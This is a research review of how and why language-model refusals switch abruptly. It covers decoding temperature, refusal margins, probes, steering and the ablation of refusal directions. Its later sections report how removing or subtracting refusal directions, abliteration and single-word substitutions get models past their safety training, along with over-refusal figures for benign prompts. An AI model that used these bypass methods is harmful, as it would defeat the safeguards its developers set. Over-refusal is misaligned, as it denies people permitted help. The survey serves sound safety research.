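# Abrupt Thresholds in Language Model Refusals and What Causes Them

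## Refusal, internal signals and what counts as an abrupt threshold

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a large language model trained to answer users' messages. Chat models comply with most requests, such as one for a bread recipe, but usually decline requests such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's house. A reply that declines a request is a refusal, and the refusal rate is the share of replies that are refusals. A threshold is the value of an input or of an internal signal at which refusal becomes more likely than compliance. It lies between the requests a model nearly always answers and those it nearly always refuses.

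Near that threshold, behaviour can change abruptly. A model can refuse one request and comply with another even when a person would struggle to say which is more harmful, and a small change to the numbers inside a running model can flip its reply. A threshold in the wrong place produces over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A request just above the threshold may need only a small change of wording to become a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. A sudden change in output may come from a switch inside the network, but a perfectly smooth internal signal can produce the same jump. Distinguishing these cases requires some terminology.

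### How a chat model writes a reply and learns to refuse

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

Greedy decoding always chooses the most likely next token. Sampling divides the tokens' scores by a number called the temperature, T, then draws a token at random according to the resulting probabilities. Suppose the only possible first tokens are "I" (as in "I cannot"), with a score of 2, and "Sure", with a score of 1. Sampling begins a refusal 73% of the time at T = 1 and 62% of the time at T = 2, while greedy decoding always does.

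Language models are first trained to predict the next token in huge amounts of text, and at that stage a model will continue almost any request. Developers add refusal later, often with preference methods. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) names two such methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies and the model learns to produce the sort they prefer. Direct preference optimisation trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse replies. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive replies, training models to refuse unsafe requests has been the most common approach to safety, though a growing line of work tries to improve what a safe reply contains.

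The refusals that come out of this training look much alike. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, refused 91 harmful requests in one of Howard and colleagues' tests, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". Because the openings are so uniform, researchers can measure a model's tendency to refuse from the probabilities it gives to the first token of its reply. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) listed the tokens that usually begin each model's refusals and added up their probabilities at that position. They then took the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of that total to the probability of all other tokens. This is a refusal margin, the model's score for beginning a refusal minus its score for beginning an answer. A margin of zero means a 50% chance of refusal, 2.2 means 90% and −2.2 means 10%.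 For Google's Gemma models, they needed only one token, the "I" of "I cannot". The measure is rough, since an answer that opened with "I would suggest" would also count as a refusal, but it requires no generated text and no judge.

### Reading and changing the internal state

The model computes the scores by passing each token through a stack of layers (28 in Qwen2.5-7B). At each layer, it represents the token as a list of numbers, typically thousands long, called an activation. A list of just two numbers is enough to illustrate how researchers use activations.

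Suppose that at some layer the average activation is (4, 3) over many harmful requests and (1, −1) over many harmless ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives the arrow (3, 4), which points in a direction along which harmfulness varies. Arditi and colleagues found their directions this way, using 128 requests of each kind. A projection is a single number that measures how far an activation lies along a direction. The arrow (3, 4) has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives an arrow of length 1, (0.6, 0.8). A new request with activation (2, 1) then has a projection of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The harmful average projects to 4.8 and the harmless average to −0.2, so the new request falls between them, slightly closer to the harmless average.

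A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Howard and colleagues trained one to predict, from the activation at the last token of the prompt, whether greedy decoding would produce a refusal. Across seven models, the chance that a randomly chosen refused request got a higher probe score than a randomly chosen answered one was between 0.992 and 0.996, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Refusal can therefore be predicted before the model generates the first word of its reply, but a probe cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe found.

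Researchers can intervene by steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the change as an added term αv, where v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. For example, if v = (3, 4) and α = 0.5, the activation (2, 1) becomes (3.5, 3) and its projection onto v rises from 2 to 4.5. Arditi and colleagues asked Gemma 7B for three health benefits of yoga. The model listed them without steering, but when they added the refusal direction, it declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

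Ablation removes a direction or component to see what depends on it. For example, removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the vector (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection onto that direction is zero. When Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in open chat models, the models refused harmful requests much less often, which is evidence that the direction contributed to refusals and was not merely present.

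### Three different jumps

Researchers apply the word "abrupt" to three kinds of curve, and they differ in what runs along the horizontal axis.

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and in a setting where the model could act through software tools. They plotted the refusal rate against each request's projection onto a harm direction and defined the threshold as the point where the curve crossed 50%. The threshold was higher with tools in every model, and Llama-3.1-8B went from refusing 94% of the requests to refusing under 10%. The curve was also close to a step with tools and comparatively flat in conversation. This difference in steepness is less certain, because in five of the eight models the conversational threshold lay below every harmful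 request in the set. In those models, the requests covered only the top of the conversational curve, where even a steep curve looks flat.

A shift in a model's refusal threshold differs from a decline in its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studies models that accept pictures as well as text, separates the two using signal detection theory, a method from psychology. It converts the refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests into positions on a bell curve. The distance between the positions measures how well the model separates the two sets of requests, and their average, with the sign reversed, gives the threshold. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and after some change refuses 95% and 18%, the separation stays at about 2.56 while the threshold falls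 from 0 to about −0.36. The model then refuses more requests of both kinds but is no better at telling them apart.

The second curve keeps the request fixed and varies the steering strength, α. One steering experiment reported a tipping point on such a curve, and there are general reasons to expect a similar shape. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved, for a simplified language model, that the probability of a steered concept rises with α in an S-shaped curve. They then tested eleven real models on concepts such as joy and evil and found mostly the same shape. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) propose that each extra unit of steering adds a constant amount to the log-odds of the behaviour. Equal steps in log-odds change the probability very little when it is near 0% or 100% and a lot when it is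 near 50%. For moderate steering, their fitted model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out behaviour.

Bigelow and colleagues asked models to agree or disagree with statements typical of some personality, which is a different task from refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports refusal curves for several directions. Refusals rise steeply with α along directions derived from safety and content-policy refusals, and more gradually along those derived from refusals of requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Steepness therefore depends on both the model and the direction. It also depends on units, because doubling a vector's length halves the α needed to reach the same place.

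The last of the three curves follows the text token by token. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) records a margin at every token of 720 replies to jailbreak attempts on four models. (Its margin is compliance minus refusal, so the sign is the reverse of the one used here.) The average margins of successful and failed attempts differed by more than one standard deviation within the first five tokens. In one pair of replies from the model Mistral to the same harmful question, the failed attempt tipped towards refusal at the fifth token, and the successful one at the forty-second, too late to make much difference. The refusal cliff in reasoning models, a sudden fall in the internal refusal signal just before the answer begins, is also a jump from one token position to the next.

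A model can show any one of these jumps without the others. For example, its refusal rate might rise gradually as requests become more harmful, even if each reply shifts sharply toward refusing or complying at its first word.

### How a smooth signal gives a sharp switch

A small formula shows how little is needed for a jump. Let h be perceived harm, for instance the projection of a request's activation onto a harm direction, and let τ be the threshold. Suppose the refusal margin is a straight line in h:

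margin = k(h − τ)

Here k says how strongly the margin responds to harm. If the reply can open in only two ways, with a refusal or with an answer, then dividing the scores by the temperature and applying softmax gives

P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(h − τ)/T))

In this model, the margin and the chance of refusal both change smoothly with h. With k = 4, τ = 1 and T = 1, a request with h = 0.99 has a margin of −0.04 and a 49% chance of refusal, while one with h = 1.01 has a margin of +0.04 and a 51% chance. That difference is too small to notice in a handful of replies. Under greedy decoding, which depends only on the sign of the margin, the same network's refusal rates for these two requests are 0% and 100%.

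The width of the threshold is the change in the signal h that takes the refusal rate from 10% to 90%, and a narrower width means a steeper curve. The refusal probability is 10% when the margin is −2.197T and 90% when it is +2.197T (2.197 is the natural logarithm of 9), so the width is 4.39T/k. With k = 4 and T = 1, the width is 1.10, from h = 0.45 to h = 1.55.

| k | T | Refusal at h = 0.99 | Refusal at h = 1.01 | 10% to 90% width |
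|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 49.5% | 50.5% | 2.20 |
| 4 | 1 | 49% | 51% | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 46% | 54% | 0.27 |
| 40 | 1 | 40% | 60% | 0.11 |
| 4 | greedy | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The threshold's width depends only on the ratio of T to k, so someone who sees only the replies cannot distinguish a network that responds sharply to harm from one that responds gradually but runs at low temperature. Recording the margin makes it possible to tell them apart, because temperature is applied after the model computes its scores. A refusal rate that jumps while the margin changes linearly suggests that decoding causes the jump, whereas a jump in the margin itself means the cause is in the network's earlier computation.

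Averaging can mislead in the opposite direction, by making abrupt changes look gradual. If a hundred requests under greedy decoding have thresholds spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, each flips at a single point, but the group's refusal rate climbs steadily across that range. Bigelow and colleagues note that their smooth curves fit averages of model behaviour better than they fit the raw data. A gradual curve over many prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model's response to any one prompt changes gradually.

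The formula leaves out three things that could each cause real abruptness: replies can open in more than two ways, the margin need not be a straight line, and the model keeps choosing after the first token.

### Four places the abruptness could come from

A nonlinear step inside the network is the most interesting candidate. Some component might stay inactive until the harm signal reaches a certain level, then activate others that push towards refusal, so the margin would jump even though h did not. The tool experiment is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Rodríguez and colleagues could still read harmfulness from the activations in both settings, so the change seems to lie in how the network converts harm into refusal. But their curves show finished replies, which everything else on this list can also affect.

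Greedy decoding hides the size of the margin. Arditi and colleagues used it for all the replies they evaluated, and under that rule a margin of 0.01 and a margin of 10 produce the same opening. Howard and colleagues took requests that seven models refused under greedy decoding and sampled new replies at T = 2, a high setting. On average, 91.9% of the refusals persisted. By the formula, a margin of 4 gives 98% refusal at T = 1 and 88% at T = 2, so most of these requests seem to be far from the threshold. But depending on the model and the test set, between 14.5% and 38% of the refused requests got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries.

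Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found the same unevenness with 876 harmful requests and four models. At T = 1, repeating a request with five random seeds changed the label of the reply for 13% to 24% of requests, depending on the model. The changes were concentrated in requests to reproduce copyrighted text, whose harmfulness is debatable, while labels for requests about self-harm rarely changed. Even at T = 0, where sampling plays no part, 5% to 12% of labels changed. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the model that did the labelling. Rounding can matter only where two tokens are almost tied, because a tiny difference can then change which token greedy decoding picks and lead to a different reply.

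A third possibility is that the first few tokens of a reply largely determine whether the rest refuses or complies. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a recipe is unlikely to follow "I'm sorry, but I". In the worked example, the chance of refusal at h = 1.01 is 51%, but each individual reply still tends to be either a refusal or an answer. An exception appears in one of Arditi and colleagues' examples, where a Qwen model with its refusal direction removed opened with a standard refusal phrase and then complied.

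Yes-or-no labels are the fourth, and they enter at two stages. In training, labelling each request "refuse" or "comply" leaves no room for a partial answer, and learning to match these labels pushes the margin away from zero on both sides, which amounts to raising k. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the resulting boundaries as "brittle" and "binary", and proposes penalising unsafe output in proportion to its severity. If training labels are the root cause, the step would be a real feature of the network, produced by training on those labels.

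The labels used in scoring, by contrast, can create an apparent step that is not in the replies. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of twelve stock phrases. When one altered model was asked for proof that the Earth is flat, it explained that the Earth is round, and the reply scored zero for refusal. The Qwen reply that opened with a refusal phrase and then complied scored as a refusal. Arditi and colleagues added a second score, for harmful content, to catch such cases. Larsen allowed a middle label, which 10.9% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies received. A scheme with only two labels would have had to assign each of those replies to one or the other. The same doubt applies to the near-step in the tool setting. Rodríguez and colleagues measured compliance there with a yes-or-no check for a particular function call, but used a judge model to score the conversational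 replies. They accept that such differences may explain part of the gap.

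## Frontier models given requests of rising harm

The most direct way to look for a threshold is to give a model requests of increasing harm and see where it starts to refuse. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) did this with four models that were among the strongest of their time: Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI and Llama 3.1 405B from Meta. The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, and each had a harm level from 1 to 5. Level 1 covered safe educational questions, level 2 edgy but harmless ones, level 3 borderline requests and level 4 likely harmful ones. Level 5 requests came from AdvBench, a public collection of plainly harmful requests. Level 3 had 100 requests, and every other level had 50.

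Each request also had two paraphrases, making three wordings per request and 900 replies per model. Llama received some additional variants. The model first predicted whether it would refuse, then answered the same request in a new conversation that did not include the prediction. An automated classifier labelled each reply as a full refusal, a partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and Gondil merged these into "refused" and "complied".

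The refusal rate rose from 0.3% at level 3 to 57% at level 4, though the paper does not name the model these rates describe. Gondil concludes that models either almost always comply with a request or almost always refuse it, "with relatively sharp transitions" between the two. The two rates probably do not hold for GPT-5.2, which refused 75 requests in some wordings and answered them in others. If it had refused almost nothing at level 3, most of those 75 would have had to come from the 100 requests at levels 4 and 5, including the AdvBench ones.

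### Five levels without a scale

How steep the rise from 0.3% to 57% is depends on how far apart levels 3 and 4 are in harm, which nobody measured. The levels are labels in a known order. At a temperature of 1, Gondil's two rates correspond to margins, k(h − τ), of about −5.8 and +0.3, a difference of 6.1. The more strongly a model responds to harm, the smaller the increase in h needed to produce that difference. Gondil asked each model to rate the harm of every request from 1 to 5, but used the ratings only to study errors in the predictions. Plotting the results against those ratings would at least have put the model's own judgement of harm on the horizontal axis.

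The level of risk at which refusals begin also varies widely between models. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave a panel of models the same biology prompts in several tiers of risk. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.6%, for Amazon Nova Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. Three models refused more than half of the prompts in the benign tier, which were written as legitimate research requests. A refusal rate pooled over several models would therefore mostly reflect which models were included.

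Some models show no jump in refusals as harm rises. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) gave OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, requests whose harm lay in the user's intent. The model refused 0%, 17%, 0% and 17% of them at four increasing levels of severity. The paper attributes this to the model's refusals responding to harm on the surface of a request and only weakly to intent. Making the intent more harmful would then barely change the signal that drives refusal, even if a person considered the final requests severe.

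### Why the middle band is empty

Gondil's other argument for a sharp switch is that each model had at most one request that it refused in 40% to 60% of its replies.

With three replies, the only possible shares are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and none of them lies in that band. A model that tossed a fair coin for every reply would give mixed answers to about 225 of the 300 requests and still leave the band empty. The one exception was a question about explosives, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused half the time. A share of one half needs an even number of replies, so one of the three was probably missing from the data. (Llama's additional variants allow other shares for some of its requests.)

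The number of mixed requests is better evidence. It was between 32 and 38 for each Claude model, 75 for GPT-5.2 and 18 for Llama, or roughly 12%, 25% and 6% of the set. Most requests therefore got the same treatment in all three wordings, which is unsurprising because 100 requests were at the two safest levels and 50 at the most harmful one. The counts do not show whether the models were as consistent near the threshold. If every level-4 reply had the same 57% chance of being a refusal, all three replies to a request would agree only 26% of the time, and about 37 of the 50 level-4 requests would be mixed, which is close to each Claude model's total across all levels. Gondil does not break the mixed requests down by level, so the published figures fit both clustering and its opposite, something near a coin toss on every level-4 request.

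Three replies are also too few to catch much of the variation. A request that a model refuses 10% of the time will get three matching replies in 73% of such tests. Because each wording got only one reply, a mixed result could come from the change of wording or from random sampling.

Merging four labels into two also hides the difference between full and partial refusals, such as declining one part of a request and offering to help with another. The main analysis counts both as refusals. When Gondil counted only full refusals, the accuracy of GPT-5.2's predictions fell from 88.9% to 56.8%. The predictions had not changed, so at least 32% of GPT-5.2's replies must have been partial refusals. Llama's accuracy changed by only 0.3 points, because it tends either to refuse outright or to answer. This tendency may also explain why Llama had so few mixed requests. Gondil attributes the low count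 to how often Llama predicted a refusal, but the count is based on Llama's replies in a separate conversation, which its predictions could not affect.

The predictions give some information about where the threshold lies. Gondil analyses them with signal detection theory, which *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* applies to refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted its own behaviour correctly 93% of the time, and in 60 of its 63 errors it predicted a refusal but then answered. Its error rate was 20.7% at level 4 and 9.0% at level 3. Sonnet 4 apparently refuses at a higher level of harm than it predicts. On mixed requests, accuracy fell to between 56% and 79% depending on the model, but some of that drop is automatic, because a model that makes the same prediction for all three wordings of a mixed request can be right about at most two of them.

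### Asking the same question again

Repeating a request word for word removes the effect of wording. Larsen did this twenty times per request, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. For more than half of the requests, all twenty replies received the same label. But for 7.9% of requests, mostly those for copyrighted text, the most common label covered only 40% to 60% of the replies.

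Part of this instability comes from the judge, the model that labels the replies. To measure the judge's share of the label changes at temperature 0, Larsen looked for requests whose five replies were exactly the same. Llama 3.1 8B had 643 of these, and the judge gave inconsistent labels to one. Qwen 2.5 7B had 154, and the judge gave inconsistent labels to nine. The judge therefore caused at least nine of Qwen's 81 label changes at temperature 0. If it were equally inconsistent on the rest of Qwen's replies, it would account for about 51 of the 81, although this estimate extrapolates from an unusual subset.

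The number of labels also affects how many requests appear to flip. Across all twenty settings, 24.9% of requests changed label at least once when "partial" was a separate category. Counting partial replies as compliance lowered this to 17.8%, and counting them as refusals lowered it to 11.4%, less than half the original share.

Larsen's models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested commercial models as they stood in August 2026. The paper is mainly about a persuasion technique, but its preparatory screening is a large survey of refusals. Six models, among them Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each answered 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets. When a model refused a prompt from outside the harmful group, Jordan gave it the same prompt four more times.

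Few of those prompts drew mixed answers. The share ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 sol to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Opus 5 at 10.1%. These figures include only replies that two judge models classified the same way. Judges disagree most about borderline replies, so this rule discards many of the replies that would show that a prompt draws mixed answers. Under a looser rule that counted every disputed reply as a non-refusal, the shares rose to between 21.8% and 34.5%. Jordan advises treating the shares as orders of magnitude and not using them to rank the models.

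The selection of prompts also lowers the count. Jordan retried only prompts that a model had refused at the first attempt, so a prompt that a model refuses one time in ten had a 90% chance of never being retried. Sampling settings may also affect the count. Jordan left every model at its provider's defaults, and in the main experiment GPT-5.6 sol often gave identical replies, which suggests that its default is close to deterministic. The model with the fewest mixed prompts might have little randomness in its sampling rather than a sharp internal switch.

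*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) sampled ten replies per prompt from eight open models at a temperature of 1, and found many prompts that a model refused only some of the time. For 321 of 1,353 harmful prompts, Qwen3.5-4B refused in at most 80% of its replies, and its average refusal rate on those prompts was 39%. All eight models refused some harmless and some harmful prompts about half the time. The harmful prompts came from a collection of adversarial requests, filtered to be hard to recognise from vocabulary alone, so they are more ambiguous than ordinary harmful requests. The results show that intermediate refusal rates exist, but not how common they are in normal use.

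### Refusals the model never wrote

A refusal from a commercial service may not come from the chat model. Providers can put a separate classifier in front of the model to read the request and block it before or during the reply. Jordan used information returned by the providers' software to distinguish these blocks from refusals the model wrote.

For Opus 5, the classifier blocked 794 of the 7,664 prompts and the model refused 790, so the classifier accounted for just over half of all refusals. Of the blocked prompts, 517 came from sets that their makers had labelled benign. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the classifier blocked 17.4% and the model refused another 6.2%. Blocks were much rarer on other services. GPT-5.6 sol had 146, the two Gemini models had 38 and 19, and no input classifier intervened for Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 mini.

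A commercial service may screen requests with a classifier that blocks everything above some score. This produces a perfect step in refusals at that score, regardless of how the model itself would have responded. A plot of the service's refusals against harm may therefore combine the classifier's threshold with the model's own. Experiments on open models avoid this problem because researchers run the models on their own machines, without such a classifier.

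### Real harm and alarming words

Harmful requests tend to contain alarming words, so a rise in refusals from one harm level to the next could be a response to either. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, separated the two with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. Kwon fixed a list of alarming words and the labels for each prompt before looking at any results, then assembled four groups of 120 existing prompts. The harmful ones were AdvBench requests with and without words from the list. The harmless ones were questions from XSTest, a test set written to sound dangerous (how to kill a Python process, for example), and everyday instructions from a set called Alpaca. The model's refusal rates were:

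| | Alarming wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless request | 59% | 8% |

Kwon then fitted a logistic regression, which is the margin formula with two yes-or-no inputs. Real harm added 5.12 to the log-odds of refusal, and alarming wording added 2.20. Kwon concludes that refusal depends mainly on harm and, to a lesser extent, on wording.

The ranking of the coefficients is more trustworthy than their values. The model refused every harmful prompt, so a larger coefficient for harm would always fit the data a little better, and no finite value is best. The figure of 5.12 must therefore come from the fitting method, probably from a penalty on large coefficients. The coefficient for wording seems to have shrunk as well, since refusal rates of 59% and 8% imply a difference in log-odds of about 2.8. Kwon points out that the two harmless groups come from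 different test sets and differ in style as well as vocabulary, so this difference is an upper limit on the effect of the words.

Kwon also detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. In Jordan's screening, that method gave a refusal rate of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini, compared with 20.9% from the judges. For Opus 5, it gave 7.0%, compared with 11.5% from the judges. The 59% could therefore be too high or too low.

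Kwon repeated the test on SmolLM2, a small model that refuses harmful requests less reliably, to avoid the 100% ceiling. It refused 66% of the harmful prompts with alarming words, 59% of those without and only 12% of the harmless but alarming ones. The coefficients were 2.83 for harm and 0.55 for wording. This result is more informative because the refusal rates for both harmful groups could have risen or fallen, yet alarming words made a difference of only seven points between them.

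Whether a model answers a request can depend more on what it is asked to produce than on the topic. Jordan took 265 cases in which a model had given mixed answers to a prompt for something usable, such as a procedure, a script or a template, and tested a rewritten version of each that asked for an explanation of the same subject. The models answered 263 of the 265 rewrites every time, compared with about 29 expected from random variation alone. This shows that a model can discuss a topic freely and still give mixed answers when asked for something usable, but the rewrites change the requests too much to show a steep threshold.

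Earlier turns in a conversation can change how often a model refuses the same request. Jordan's main experiment tested mildly contentious questions, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. Opus 5 answered 29.3% of these questions when asked directly and 65.8% when it had just declined a more extreme version. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer rate instead fell from 24.7% to 1.7%.

### Changing a single word

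Even if wording is secondary when harm is obvious, it might still decide cases near the threshold. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding a single harm-related word, unrelated to the request, to the end of each of 130 harmful prompts. Refusal rates rose in all eight models, by 10 to 49 percentage points. In a separate conversation, Qwen3.5-4B, one of the eight, could usually name the word that did not belong.

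They also replaced words instead of adding them. In harmless prompts that a model tended to refuse, they swapped one influential word for a synonym without harmful associations. This lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model, while swapping an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points. In harmful prompts, a similar substitution lowered refusal by 8 to 23 points. The harmfulness of the replies, scored automatically, rose by at most 4 points, so many of the prompts that were no longer refused evidently drew replies with little dangerous content.

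The edited prompts may often no longer ask for the same thing, so these results may partly reflect changes in meaning rather than sensitivity to wording. Zhang and colleagues had two further models check the edits. One accepted 61% of the substitutions in harmless prompts and 58% of those in harmful prompts as the same request, while the other accepted 79% and 71%. Among edits that both models accepted, refusal fell by 2 to 16 points for harmless prompts and by 1 to 10 points for harmful ones. Changing a single word can therefore push a request over the threshold without changing its meaning, but the headline figures overstate how often that happens.

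The same experiments are among the few that show the shape of the response. Zhang and colleagues scored 71,583 words by how far each one, placed at the end of a prompt, moved Qwen3.5-4B's activations along a direction derived from harm-related words. They then picked new words from eight bands of that ranking and added them to prompts that the model refused about half the time. The lowest band reduced refusal by 17 points and the highest raised it by 37, and refusal rose at every step from one band to the next. In each of the other seven models, tested with its own ranking, refusal rose at five to seven of the seven steps.

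Here the horizontal axis is a measured internal quantity, unlike Gondil's five levels, and the refusal rate rises gradually along it. Each point is an average over many prompts, so responses to individual prompts could still be steeper.

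## One internal direction that controls refusal

Zhang and colleagues moved a model's activations along a harm direction by changing words, which also changes much else. Arditi and colleagues had intervened directly on the activations in 2024, and the idea that a single direction controls refusal comes from their result.

### Two causal tests

Researchers call the difference between two average activations, such as the arrow (3, 4), a difference-in-means direction. It varies across layers and across the few tokens between the user's request and the model's reply. Arditi and colleagues compared all these directions on 64 further prompts. They kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing other behaviour least, then tested it on new requests.

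To test whether refusal depends on the direction, Arditi and colleagues removed it from every activation, at every layer and token, so that the model could not represent it while responding to 100 harmful requests. They also added the direction at a single layer while the model responded to 100 everyday instructions, to see whether that alone would cause refusals.

They ran both tests on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all the harmful requests and few of the harmless ones. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

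After the intervention, 11 of the 13 models scored within the margin of error of their originals on standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics, which suggests that they didn't stop refusing because the intervention had damaged them. However, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Some of the test's questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse.

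The evidence that this direction is necessary for refusal is weaker than the evidence that it is sufficient. Arditi and colleagues also tested six of the models on a separate set of 159 harmful requests, with and without the system prompt, the instructions that the developer places before the conversation. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of requests that receive a harmful answer.

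| Model | Unaltered | Direction removed | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines. With that prompt, the two larger Llama-2 models still gave few harmful answers, so they could apparently refuse without the direction. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the model families also differ in how they respond to system prompts in general, because the prompt's content did not seem to explain the whole gap.

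"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" offers "an existence proof" and leaves open what the direction represents. It might represent harm or danger, for example, and the model might refuse as a result.

### What a single number would explain

A cut-off on a single projection would explain a sharp switch if that projection controls refusal. If two independent signals control refusal, the threshold is a boundary between two regions, and the amount of one signal needed for a refusal may depend on the level of the other.

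But the two tests cannot show that a threshold exists. In the worked example with the arrow (3, 4), the harmful average projected to 4.8 and the harmless average to −0.2. Removing the direction moves the harmful average from 4.8 to 0, and adding the whole arrow, which has length 5, moves the harmless average from −0.2 to 4.8. Each intervention crosses all or nearly all of the gap between the averages, so the results would be the same whether refusal rises gradually or abruptly within it. Researchers have to vary the steering strength to distinguish the two.

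### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started from a random direction and adjusted it so that adding more of it would steadily raise the chance of refusal, and removing it would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones.

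They then looked for cones of such directions. A two-dimensional cone is the wedge between two arrows at right angles. In every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions controlled refusal. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones, possibly because their activations are longer lists of numbers, which leaves room for more directions.

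Directions at right angles can still belong to one mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions in Gemma 2 2B, the other also became weaker in later layers. They therefore searched for directions where removing either one leaves the other's presence unchanged at every layer. They found several that each controlled refusal on their own, though those found later did so less well. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together suppressed refusal better than removing the difference-in-means direction. This is the best evidence that refusal has several separate causes. However, Wollschläger and colleagues generated the search's target replies with the difference-in-means direction, and they accept that using the same targets throughout may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

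Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, also found that removing several directions suppressed refusal more than removing one in all eight models they tested, by 6 to 73 percentage points. The directions were often closely aligned, so they could equally be imperfect estimates of one signal or separate signals.

*Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models*, a 2025 forum post, reports that removing one direction is no longer enough to suppress refusals in recent models, especially those above about 4 billion parameters. In Qwen3 8B and 14B, removing several directions reduced refusals where removing one had not. The post also mentions attack success as low as zero for Llama 3.2 3B. These were small experiments by one author, who used other language models as judges.

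Yet in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) controlled refusal in two of the same models with one vector. Subtracting it at a single layer bypassed refusal on 85% of harmful requests in Llama 3.2 3B and 83% in Qwen3 8B with its reasoning mode off. One direction can therefore be enough in these models, and the failures in the forum post may come from how the direction was estimated or removed.

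*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested whether newer models are harder to abliterate, or edit so that they stop refusing, using five pairs of older and newer releases. After direction-based removal, the difference in refusal rate between the newer and older models on 972 harmful prompts ranged from a 1-point decrease to a 37-point increase. Only the increase in the OLMo pair clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs. Gemma's increase came from one collection of prompts about malicious code, and the newer Gemma model refused less than the older one on public test sets. Removal has not become uniformly harder, and where refusal does survive, extra directions are only one possible explanation. Young notes that later layers can partly make up for a removed component, and that changes in a model's architecture can weaken the same edit.

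A single refusal signal can be present at many layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing each layer's own difference-in-means direction works about as well as removing one direction everywhere, even if the removal skips the layer that supplied the best single direction. No single layer is therefore essential. This redundancy doesn't require a separate signal at each layer, because each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so the same signal is available at many layers. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers was no more effective than removing one, which also suggests that these directions are versions of the same signal.

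In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) give the most direct count of the directions needed to control refusal. They intervened on one, two, three or five directions at once. For refusals that come from safety training, using more than one direction did not improve control in either Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.1-8B. They also obtained directions in three ways, and distinct directions often worked about equally well.

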